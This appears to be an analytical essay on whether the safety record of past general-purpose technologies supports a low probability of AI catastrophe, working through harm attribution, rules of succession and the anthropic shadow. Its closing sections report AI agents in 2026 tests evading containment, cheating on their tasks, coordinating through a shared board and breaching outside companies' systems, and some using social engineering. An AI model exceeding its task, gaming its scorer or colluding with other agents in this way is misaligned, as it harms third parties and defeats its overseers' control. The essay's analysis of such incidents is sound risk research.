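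Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend their approach in a later review of the field, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They list six characteristics of a general-purpose technology, one of which is that it has no close substitutes. This rules out screws and felt-tip pens. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, and they count lasers as general-purpose technologies, although lasers are not among the original 24. They note that lasers are used in places from hospitals to shops but caused little upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy.

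Weapons are mostly missing from the list of general-purpose technologies. In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the inventions that had changed the whole world. Unger, in *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800*, reads the compass as Bacon's symbol for a group of advances in navigation and shipping. He reports that Lipsey and his co-authors found only two general-purpose technologies between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries, printing and the three-masted sailing ship. Gunpowder is therefore the only one of Bacon's three inventions without a counterpart on the modern list.

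That is reasonable if the aim is to explain economic growth. Gunpowder was useful in mines and quarries, but most industries had no use for it. But when people use the same list to judge danger, the criteria favour a clean record because they leave out technologies whose main use is killing.

The academic literature may lean the same way, because scholars who study war have had little part in deciding what belongs in the class. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on how electricity and AI change military power, reports that of 365 articles in the journal archive JSTOR that use the term "general purpose technology", 262 were in economics and only 33 in political science and international relations.

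The table below covers seven of the 24 technologies and adds chemistry, because explosives and poison gas are too important to leave out. It is not a representative sample because it favours technologies with serious harms. Writing and the water wheel, for example, would have much better records. Many of the figures are rough.

| Technology | Worst direct harm | Worst harm from what it made possible | Time until people recognised the harm |
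|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of animals | Injuries from livestock | Epidemics of diseases that crossed from animals, probably including measles | Thousands of years |
| Three-masted sailing ship | Shipwrecks | The transatlantic slave trade, which took about 12 million people from Africa; epidemics that killed tens of millions in the Americas | Decades for the epidemics; centuries before states banned the slave trade |
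| Steam engine | Boiler explosions, including one on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 that killed more than 1,000 people | Climate change from burning coal | Explosions: at once. Warming: more than a century |
| Internal combustion engine | Road accidents, now about 1.2 million deaths a year | Climate change from burning oil; mechanised warfare | Accidents: at once. Warming: decades |
| Electricity | Electrocutions and fires | Climate change from coal-fired power stations; a part in nuclear weapons | Accidents: a few years at most. Warming: decades |
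| Chemistry (not among the 24) | The Bhopal gas leak of 1984, which killed thousands | High explosives, poison gas and the Nazi gas chambers | Weapons: at once. Damage to the ozone layer: decades |
| Aeroplane | A runway collision in Tenerife in 1977 that killed 583 people | The bombing of cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki | About ten years |
| Computer | Faulty flight software that contributed to two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people | A part in the design of hydrogen bombs | At once, but in secret |

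In every row, the harm in the third column is far larger than the harm in the second. People also recognised the direct harms sooner, usually because someone died in an obvious way. The harms they took longest to recognise were diseases and changes to the atmosphere, which had invisible causes and effects that appeared far away or much later.

### Which harms belong to a technology

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to assign to a particular technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed huge amounts of electricity to enrich uranium. Its chemists separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and its physicists used punched-card machines to calculate how an implosion would behave. Aeroplanes carried the bombs to Japan. Electricity, chemistry and computing therefore count as having helped to create a means of destroying civilisation only if the bomb is assigned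 to everything it required, rather than to nuclear physics alone.

The attribution problem is whether to count the harm a technology makes possible or only the harm it causes directly. The answer determines whether the record of electricity and other technologies is free of catastrophe.

The economics of general-purpose technologies supports counting both the benefits and the harms of what electricity enabled. Bekar and his co-authors treat a technology as general-purpose partly because of what it enables. For example, electricity helped to enable the computer, which enabled the internet. *Engines of Power* likewise says that the benefits come from how related technologies change in response. On this approach, electricity gets part of the credit for computers and washing machines. It would be odd to credit electricity with the computer but leave out the hydrogen bomb that the computer helped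 to design.

But this reasoning can be taken too far, because the bomb also required steel, writing and agriculture. If every harm that could not have happened without a technology counts against it, then Hiroshima counts against writing, and nearly every old technology has the same terrible record. Such records would not help identify which new technologies to worry about.

One way to limit this is to count the separate decisions between the technology and the harm. Before electricity could contribute to the atomic bombings, a government had to spend about two billion dollars developing the bomb and then decide to use it. The slave trade also needed merchants, investors and states that chose to take part. A defender of premise 2 can fairly say that people did these things and the technology gave them the means.

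Climate change is much harder to set aside in this way. Steam engines released carbon dioxide in normal use, and each one added a little to the total. The table lists climate change among the harms that steam made possible, because the damage came from the vast coal economy that grew up around the engine, but it could equally be listed as a direct harm. Even someone who counts only direct harms is therefore left with one very large unresolved case, because nobody yet knows how bad the warming will be.

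Counting harms technology by technology can also make one disaster look like several. Nuclear weapons appear in some form in three rows of the table, and climate change in three, because several technologies contributed to each. Adding up the rows to get a base rate would therefore overstate how often things go badly wrong.

Another objection is that the table omits benefits. Chemistry produced poison gas, but it also produced the fertilisers that feed a large part of humanity, and electric light replaced gas lamps that set fire to houses. For ordinary harm, the net effect is usually the right thing to measure, and most of the 24 technologies have probably done much more good than harm. The objection matters less for extinction, because earlier benefits would do nothing for the people who died or for anyone who might have lived afterwards.

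### Harm that builds up slowly

Premise 2 is usually about a single terrible event, and no technology on the list has produced one that ended civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as such an event, "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that most writing on AI also assumes a single event and so misses another way a civilisation could fail.

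The paper calls the familiar kind of danger **decisive** risk, the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes human extinction or irreversible decline. **Accumulative** risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until it collapses from a further shock, not necessarily a large one, that it could once have survived.

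Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen. A small failure in one system spreads to whatever depends on it. Other systems amplify the failure, and some of its effects feed back to where it began. If the network is already fragile enough, it crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

The blackout of August 2003 is a real example of the early steps. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and a software fault kept the alarms from warning the operators. The failure spread across the grid, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Most of them had it back within a couple of days. The blackout shows that a small fault can spread widely and that a society in good order can recover from it, whereas accumulative risk concerns what would happen to a society that was no longer in good order.

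For AI, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fake material has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it explains the mechanism without showing that it is likely. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. A sceptic could reply that society has survived despite centuries of complaints that new technologies were wearing it down.

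The best historical support for accumulative harm comes from climate change, which Kasirzadeh uses as a parallel. Each emission is minor, but together they may do irreversible damage. The other parallel is the build-up of nuclear weapons, where every addition raises the danger slightly. Ord contrasts the two, because nuclear weapons appeared suddenly after a scientific breakthrough, while climate change comes from centuries of scaling up old technologies. If accumulative harm counts, the steam engine's contribution to climate change makes its record much worse than a list of explosions suggests.

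Some harms can also take much longer to recognize. A careful observer listing the dangers of steam in 1850 would have put boiler explosions first and probably added city smoke, but would not have included carbon dioxide. James Watt's engine went into commercial use in 1776, and it was 1896 before the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much coal burning could warm the planet, which he thought would be pleasant. Governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, more than two centuries after Watt's engine went into use. The internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology are younger now than steam was when Arrhenius made his calculation, so the lack of catastrophes in their records may mean that they are safe or only that too little time has passed to tell.

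Slow harm gives people more time to respond, and sometimes they use it well. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Only a handful of companies made the gases, and they could develop replacements. By contrast, almost everything people did depended on fossil fuels, and cutting emissions has been far slower. The more general-purpose a technology is, the more likely it is to resemble fossil fuels in this respect, because more of the economy depends on it by the time anyone notices the damage.

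### The record under two ways of counting

A narrow rule counts only the harm that a technology does when someone uses it as intended or when it fails. Under this rule, none of the 24 technologies has yet caused a catastrophe, meaning harm to a large share of humanity. Among accidents, car crashes come closest, but road deaths are about one in fifty deaths worldwide each year. Climate change remains an open case. Premise 2 holds up well under the narrow rule for steam, electricity and computing, the technologies people usually have in mind.

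A broad rule also counts the harms that a technology made possible, at least where it had no close substitute and the link is fairly direct. Under this rule, the three-masted ship is the most troubling entry. Bekar and colleagues write that it enabled European colonialism in the Americas, and that nothing could replace it for ocean voyages until the iron steamship. The Europeans it carried brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to people with no immunity, followed by war and forced labour. Geographers at University College London estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people had died in the Americas by 1600, roughly a tenth of the world's population at the time.

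That estimate is uncertain, because nobody knows how many people lived in the Americas in 1492. If it is even roughly right, the sailing ship, one of the 24 technologies, helped cause a catastrophe by any ordinary meaning of the word. Many of the surviving peoples also lost control of their own future, although humanity as a whole did not. People who argue from past technologies rarely mention the sailing ship, perhaps because it seems less modern than the steam engine.

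The broad rule also includes nuclear weapons, though so far only the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki belong in the record. A full-scale nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but it hasn't happened. A defender of premise 2 would be right to say that the danger of such a war is not an outcome, but a critic would also be right that a technology that helps create this danger has made the world less safe, even if the war never happens.

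For extinction, which no technology has caused, the choice of rule makes no difference.

The choice between the rules for lesser catastrophes should depend on which AI risk is being assessed. If the risk is that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, the fair comparison is with the broad record, because AI would be the enabling technology, as the ship was for smallpox. It would be inconsistent to count an engineered plague against AI but not count the epidemics of the sixteenth century against the sailing ship. If the risk is that AI will escape human control and do the damage itself, the narrow record is the closer match.

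## From a record without catastrophe to a probability

Under the narrow rule, none of the 24 technologies counts as having caused a catastrophe, while under the broad rule at least one does, the sailing ship. Getting from either record to premise 4, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is low, requires converting the count into a probability.

Dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of cases can't give the right probability for a clean record, because the result is always zero. By the same method, someone who tossed a coin twice and got two tails would conclude that it never lands heads. Statisticians have several better rules, but their estimates for this record differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Most of the difference comes from what each rule assumes before anyone looks at the record.

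### Estimates from 24 clean cases

The best-known rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. As *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts, he put the start of history 5,000 years back, which gave him 1,826,213 sunrises and no failures. His rule puts the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

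To apply the rule to technologies, suppose that each one has the same unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Suppose also that every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. This assumption is a **prior**, a probability assigned before counting the evidence. For any given p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of that over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and for n + 1 clean cases it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next case is clean after n clean ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next case is a catastrophe is therefore 1/(n + 2). After 24 clean cases, that chance is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent.

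The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and near 1. Its technical advantage is that it gives the same answer whether one works with probabilities or odds. After n clean cases it gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2), which is 2.0 per cent for 24 cases.

Both priors belong to the Beta(a, b) family. After s catastrophes in n cases, the estimate is (s + a)/(n + a + b), so a and b act like extra catastrophes and clean cases added to the record. Laplace's rule sets both to 1, and Jeffreys's sets both to 0.5. Someone who thought technological catastrophes very unlikely might choose Beta(0.01, 1), which lowers the estimate to about 0.04 per cent.

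Laplace's prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that an event never happens, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane instead gave "never" half the prior probability and spread the other half evenly across the possible rates. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the chance of an exception in the next case then shrinks with the square of n, the number of clean cases so far. The exact formula, which *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* also derives, is 1/(n + 2)², or about 0.15 per cent after 24 clean cases.

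One can also do without a prior and ask how large p could be before 24 clean cases became surprising. If p were 11.7 per cent, a run of 24 cases would stay clean only 5 per cent of the time. For n clean cases, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It is a limit, not an estimate, so the true probability could still be zero.

The table compares these methods. Its last column covers people who base the argument on steam, electricity and computing alone.

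| Method | None in 24 | One in 24 | None in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 3.8% | 7.7% | 20% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.0% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Half the prior on "never" | 0.15% | 7.7% | 4% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) prior | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 95 per cent upper bound | 11.7% | 18.3% | 63% |

Counting the sailing ship as a catastrophe doubles Laplace's estimate but multiplies the Beta(0.01, 1) estimate by about a hundred. So the estimates of people who start out most confident that technology is safe depend most on how historians classify a single case.

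Only the columns for a record with no disasters apply to extinction. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3.8 per cent both for extinction and for a catastrophe of any kind. These can't both be right, because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe. The rule uses only the number of cases and the number of disasters, so it can't account for the difference.

### How much of the answer comes from the prior

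The Beta(0.01, 1) prior is a stronger assumption than its average risk of about 1 per cent suggests. Before any history is considered, it gives an 87 per cent chance that the risk is below one in a million, so someone who starts with this prior already believes most of premise 4.

Someone else might also start at 1 per cent but hold that figure firmly, as if they had seen one catastrophe in a hundred earlier cases. In the notation above, this is Beta(1, 99). After 24 clean technologies, their estimate falls only to 0.8 per cent, twenty times the figure that Beta(0.01, 1) gives. Both people start with the same average risk and accept the same history, but one thinks the risk is probably negligible and the other thinks it is probably close to 1 per cent. Twenty-four cases are too few to settle that disagreement.

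Laplace wrote that the probability of a sunrise would be far greater for someone who knew what regulates the days and seasons. *A Natural Law of Succession* accepts this but asks what inductive inference is worth if it always requires prior knowledge. Inductive inference is still worth something for sunrises, because nearly two million cases overwhelm most priors.

### Counting years instead of technologies

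The choice of prior has stranger effects when people count years. After n periods without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives m/(n + m + 1) as the chance of at least one in the next m periods. Industrial technology is roughly 200 years old. If none of those years contained a catastrophe, the rule gives a chance of 100/301, or about 33 per cent, of at least one in the next hundred years.

That figure depends on a doubtful prior, which treats every annual probability as equally likely and so starts with an average risk of 50 per cent a year. Someone who held that view in 1826 would have given civilisation one chance in 201 of reaching 2026. Hardly anyone would have believed this at the time, so there is little reason to believe the forecast that the same prior produces now. The rule also implies that a clean record of any length has about an even chance of ending before it doubles.

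Other priors produce very different probabilities from the same 200 years. The Jeffreys prior makes the chance of a catastrophe in the next century about 18 per cent, and Beta(0.01, 1) makes it about 0.4 per cent. A defender of premise 4 can fairly reject the 33 per cent figure on the ground that its prior is absurd. But the 3.8 per cent estimate for 24 technologies comes from the same kind of prior, so the defender can't quote it as a neutral reading of history.

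Changing the length of the period has a small effect on the estimate. Counting the 200 years as 20 decades gives a 32 per cent risk over the next century, and counting them as two centuries gives 25 per cent. Splitting technologies more finely also has a small effect, as long as the forecaster splits AI too. If the 24 technologies became 240 inventions, Laplace's rule would give each new invention a risk of 0.4 per cent. If AI then counted as ten inventions, its total risk would be about 4 per cent, close to the original figure.

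The starting date matters much more. If the record begins with farming, about 10,000 years ago, the 33 per cent falls to about 1 per cent. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) get the same figure for natural extinction by counting 100 centuries without it. They call this a "naive application" of Laplace's rule and use it only to argue that nature is unlikely to cause extinction this century.

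Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses another formula for records without failures, 1/(3n), where n is the length of the record in years. For 200,000 years without human extinction, it gives a risk of about two in a million a year. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper, it gives about 0.4 per cent a year, more than two thousand times as much. The difference comes entirely from the lengths of the two records. Nuclear weapons may well be more dangerous than asteroids, but the formula uses no information about either. For the four years or so since ChatGPT appeared, the same formula would give about 8 per cent a year.

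### Why a short clean record says little about rare events

The space shuttle had also flown 24 times without losing a crew when, in January 1986, *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price recalls that NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked NASA's engineers and got estimates of about 1 in 100.

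The 24 successful flights were weak evidence about who was right. The chance of 24 flights without a disaster was more than 99.9 per cent if the managers were right, and still 79 per cent if the engineers were. Someone who began by thinking the two groups' estimates equally likely should have moved only to 56 per cent in favour of the managers, although the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

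By the same arithmetic, a record of 24 technologies without a catastrophe is decent evidence against a risk of 20 per cent per technology, since such a record would then be very unlikely. It barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from a risk of one in a million. Bringing the upper bound below 1 per cent would take 299 technologies without a catastrophe, and bringing it below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

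### Exchangeability

*Challenger*'s last launch also differed from the earlier ones because the night before had been unusually cold. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, thought the cold could make the seals fail. They argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the seals failed.

All the formulas above assume **exchangeability**, meaning that before the outcomes are known, there is no reason to think one member of the class is more likely than another to end in disaster. If the cases are exchangeable, only the number of disasters matters, not their order. *Challenger*'s last flight was not exchangeable with the earlier flights because it launched in freezing weather, so even thousands of warm launches would have been little evidence about its risk.

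A forecast that ignores exchangeability can rank risks in the wrong order. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats a standard example in which Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child a probability of 11/12 of living another year and an 80-year-old man a probability of 81/82. The rule gives the man the higher probability because he has survived more years, but his age makes him more likely than the child to die within the year.

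The 24 technologies are unlikely to be exchangeable. Someone who knew what each of them did, but not what resulted from it, would surely have worried more about biotechnology than about writing. If technologies have become more powerful over time, the early ones lengthen the record but provide little evidence about the latest. But societies have also become better at controlling technology, as they did with electrical wiring, so it isn't clear whether the old cases make the estimate too low or too high.

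Baum makes a similar objection about natural disasters. His formula assumes a constant risk, and asteroids probably arrive at about the same rate as ever. But the survival of Stone Age people is weak evidence that modern civilisation would withstand the same shock, because modern civilisation depends on power grids and long supply chains that they didn't have.

Keeping only the technologies that most resemble AI leaves very few cases. With steam, electricity and computing alone, Laplace's rule gives 20 per cent and the upper bound rises to 63 per cent. The numbers rise only because three cases are such weak evidence, not because these technologies look more dangerous. Neither a long list of cases that differ greatly from AI nor a short list that resembles it more closely supports a low probability unless the prior already favours low values.

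A defender of reference-class arguments can reply that exchangeability never holds exactly. The other textbook teams in Kahneman's example weren't identical to his own, but their record was still a better guide than his team's plan. This is a good reply as long as the forecaster adjusts for known differences. An estimate for AI therefore has to include a judgement about how AI differs from earlier technologies, which the count of past cases can't provide.

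### The anthropic shadow

Even if the cases were exchangeable, the record would still be biased, because nobody would be here to list a technology that had killed everyone. This kind of bias is called an **observation selection effect**.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the effect with supervolcanoes. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption in a given million years, and people had a 10 per cent chance of surviving one, about 500 planets would have no eruption and people would survive on about 50 of the others. Of the 550 planets where people remained, only 50, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past. Scientists on those planets who took 9 per cent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

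In this model, the error grows as events become deadlier. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people "should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of disasters missing from the record.

Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had already tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They reasoned that if cosmic events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before such an event occurred. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the events are rare. *Anthropic Shadow* reports that they put the chance of one such event, a collapse of the vacuum of space, at less than one in a billion a year.

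In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that there is no bias to correct. The 1,000 planets show what survivors would find if the risk were known to be 50 per cent, but a scientist is trying to infer the risk. A long history of survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. If each million years carried a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and each eruption had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, a species would have only about six chances in a million of lasting twenty million years.

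Let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance that people survive one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of which people survived, is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k. The last factor doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits the history best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be for a coin. Ćirković and his co-authors give an equivalent expression when they extend their model to several disasters.

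Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the history of Earth's volcanoes but is in no danger from them. Jill could have found that humanity had died out, whereas Jack, a human, could not. But they have the same geological evidence, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. He acknowledges that one could dispute his assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defends the simple estimate, though its author sees a high chance of having missed something.

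Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute makes little difference for the record of general-purpose technologies. A catastrophe that killed a third of humanity would leave billions of people to write about it, so the shadow can't hide it. In the model, Q is 1 and the bias disappears. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses the shadow to argue that failed predictions of doom should reassure nobody. That may work for predictions of extinction, but not for predictions of famine or collapse, because survivors would have remembered those events.

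The anthropic shadow could in principle matter for extinction, but critics of premise 4 have better objections. If Thomas is right, two centuries of survival are ordinary evidence, but weak evidence about a rare event because the record is so short. If Ćirković and his co-authors are right, they are no evidence at all. Ćirković and his co-authors take their examples from natural hazards whose traces go back millions of years, and they say that deep history is generally a poor source of statistics about man-made dangers. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which defends the shadow, also discusses natural catastrophes.

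### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The formulas so far treat each technology as a draw from some larger set. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes this explicit by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, and it can't put back any ball it draws.

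Bostrom attributes this record to luck rather than good judgement: "We have just been lucky." His main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large and costly programme could produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept people from getting glass.

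The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, no global authority can reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

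Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The epidemics that followed European ships to the Americas killed perhaps a tenth of humanity, so they fall short of this threshold, though Bostrom says the ships could count as a black ball for the peoples already living there.

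A forum post, *a toy model for technological existential risk*, applies Laplace's rule to the urn to estimate the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws. With 24 safe draws so far, the chance over the next ten is 10/35, about 29 per cent. Treating each draw as a fixed risk of 1/26 would give 32 per cent, which is slightly too high because each further safe draw should lower the estimate for later ones. As with other uses of Laplace's rule, the main weakness is the prior.

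Bostrom's claim about luck needs an independent reason to think that black balls are common in the urn, since we would also expect a long run of safe draws if they were rare or absent. The bomb provides part of that reason, because physics, not human caution, made it hard to build. But it is only one example. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

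*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that statistics can't settle whether the urn contains a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty. The objection applies equally to people who think the urn is safe. The essay also opposes Bostrom's policy conclusions, which include greatly increased surveillance if the hypothesis is true. One could reject those policies and still think the urn contains a black ball.

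A more serious problem is that a ball's colour can change. Vaccines and disease monitoring make an engineered virus less dangerous, so earlier inventions affect the risk from later ones. Bostrom allows for some of this. He says that vulnerabilities can open and close, and his hypothesis applies only while the world stays in its present condition. But if the colours depend on the order of the draws and on what people do between them, the draws are not exchangeable, and Laplace's rule doesn't apply.

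The hypothesis also implies very little about AI in particular. If the urn held a million balls and only one was black, the hypothesis would be true, but the next draw would almost certainly be safe. To estimate the danger from AI, one would need to know how many balls are black and whether AI resembles the black balls more than the average ball does.

### When a probability is low enough to ignore

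Even a sound estimate of 0.04 per cent would not show that the risk is small enough to ignore. Price argues, under the slogan "Big bang, low bar", that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He regards this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, since a plane carries at most a few hundred people and the world has eight billion. By that standard, 0.04 per cent is about four thousand times too high. Historical evidence alone could not show that a risk meets this standard, because an upper bound of one in 10 million would require about 30 million cases without a catastrophe.

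The comparison with aviation is loose, because airlines accept a risk on every flight, while humanity might develop such an AI only once and might gain far more from it than from a flight. But Price's main point, about the burden of proof, doesn't depend on the exact figure. Criminal courts put that burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm. Price puts the heavier burden on people who want to dismiss a danger of extinction, because wrongly dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly investigating a false one. His argument supports taking the risk seriously but doesn't establish how much people should give up to reduce it.

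One objection is that someone could forbid almost any project by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A NASA manager made a similar complaint before the *Challenger* launch when he asked Thiokol whether it wanted him to wait until April. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that experts give are "very far from tiny". His answer works only if the experts' estimates have some evidential value, and according to premise 5 they have none.

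## Differences that could make AI an exception

A forecaster has to know which differences between AI and past technologies are relevant before adjusting an estimate based on those technologies. Philosophers who study analogies have proposed tests for relevance.

### Which differences count

Someone who argues from analogy infers that something known about one thing, the source, also holds for another, the target. In premise 3, earlier general-purpose technologies are the source and AI is the target.

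Similarities and differences affect the strength of an argument from analogy only if they are relevant to its conclusion, so simply counting them is a poor way to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of an irrelevant similarity. Having the same colour is logically much like being congruent, since in both cases two things that match a third also match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the logical similarity has nothing to do with why swans flock.

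In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the predicted feature. The target must not be known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. The analogy failed the third condition when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

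In the philosopher Paul Bartha's account of analogy, which features are essential depends on what is being predicted. The argument must first state explicitly how the known features of the source, the case being reasoned from, are connected to the predicted feature. The critical features are the ones that matter to that connection. The same connection must also be able to hold in the target, the case the prediction is about, and it can't if the target lacks a critical feature.

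Electric current in a wire is a textbook analogue of water in a pipe. Doubling the pressure doubles the flow of water, and doubling the voltage doubles the current. Water is wet and current isn't, but that difference doesn't affect the prediction. The analogy fails when it is used to predict that a cut wire will spill electricity as a cut pipe spills water, because current, unlike water, needs a complete circuit to flow.

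The philosopher John Norton argues that each analogy depends on facts specific to the things compared, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal schema for judging analogies.

Under Bartha's test, premise 3 needs an explanation of why earlier technologies caused no catastrophe. Being general-purpose doesn't explain it, but the history of electrical safety suggests several better reasons. Serious harm usually required a human decision or a local fault. Building more equipment took time and money. Engineers could improve it only as fast as people can work, and the hazard didn't change in response to their precautions. AI differs in a relevant way if it lacks any of these protections, and for each one, critics of premise 3 have proposed a difference that would remove it.

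### Acting without instruction

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing the steps itself. It pursues a goal in the sense that it keeps trying different ways to reach a result, whether or not it wants anything. The path to catastrophe starts when an agent with an ordinary task takes a harmful step that nobody ordered, because that step helps it complete the task. A much more capable agent could take much larger steps, such as gaining control of computers and money, and could prevent people from stopping it.

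Most earlier technologies had no aims of their own. A dynamo, for example, does not try to stop anyone from disconnecting it. The main exception among the 24 technologies is the domestication of animals, which have their own aims but can be outthought by the farmers who keep them.

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

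Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside researchers from the testing organisation METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

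Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods, so the attack did not help them.

Many agents also recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, some perhaps only briefly.

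Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a Claude agent that used social engineering (manipulating people to get access) during cyber testing that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

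The UK institute has also run simulations, which put no real system at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the idea that this behaviour disappears as models improve.

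### The case for ordinary misconfiguration

Many security specialists see the July attack as a failure by people. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, calls it "a human failing to control the AI agents involved". Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, similarly writes that the model was doing "exactly what it was told", through gaps nobody knew were there.

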